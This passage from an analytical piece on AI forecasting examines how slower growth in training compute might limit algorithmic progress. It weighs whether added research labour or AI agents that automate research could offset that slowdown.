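The effect could be larger if better methods work mainly at large scale, because a limit on compute would then also reduce the benefit of methods that labs have already found. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that better methods do work mainly at large scale. It finds that efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for the developers using the most compute, and by far less for smaller developers.

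*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which training compute stops growing. In its model, better methods raise capability only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capability eventually stops growing too, however good the methods become. If compute growth only slowed, a sudden leap in methods would still, in a model like this, not take full effect until enough chips were available.

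### Whether better software could make up the difference

On the opposing view, labs will respond to scarce compute by improving their software faster. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", and more work on methods to make up part of the loss. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would make progress from there to month-long tasks faster than the old trend suggests.

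Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only experimental compute improves methods, so adding researchers, however many, would make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that their forecast holds only until AI research starts to accelerate itself without more chips. In an appendix, they add research labour to the model and find that enough extra labour can offset slower compute growth.

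To offset a fall in the growth of computing power from 3.0-fold to 2.4-fold, a lab would have to multiply its research labour by about 1.75 each year, on top of its previous growth. This assumes that labour and experimental compute contribute equally to better methods, and that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Few labs could hire that fast for long. AI agents could supply the extra labour much more easily, and OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling roughly every month.

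How much AI agents help when compute is scarce depends on whether they can replace experiments or only plan more of them. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, adding agents will mostly lengthen the queue for chips. The agents also run on chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments or training. If agents can instead write more efficient code, stop bad experiments early or learn more from small ones, the lab can do more research with the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a lasting shortage of compute could lead developers to work on methods that suit small training runs, as academic labs do now. Past data can't settle how far that shift would go, because it comes from years when the leading labs' compute was growing rapidly.

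A forecast should therefore link compute and software. If it slows the growth of compute but keeps methods improving threefold a year, it assumes that labs can find improvements just as quickly with fewer experiments. Slowing both in proportion assumes that AI agents add nothing to research. Running the forecast both ways shows how much of the result depends on lead times and how much on what agents can do with a fixed number of chips.
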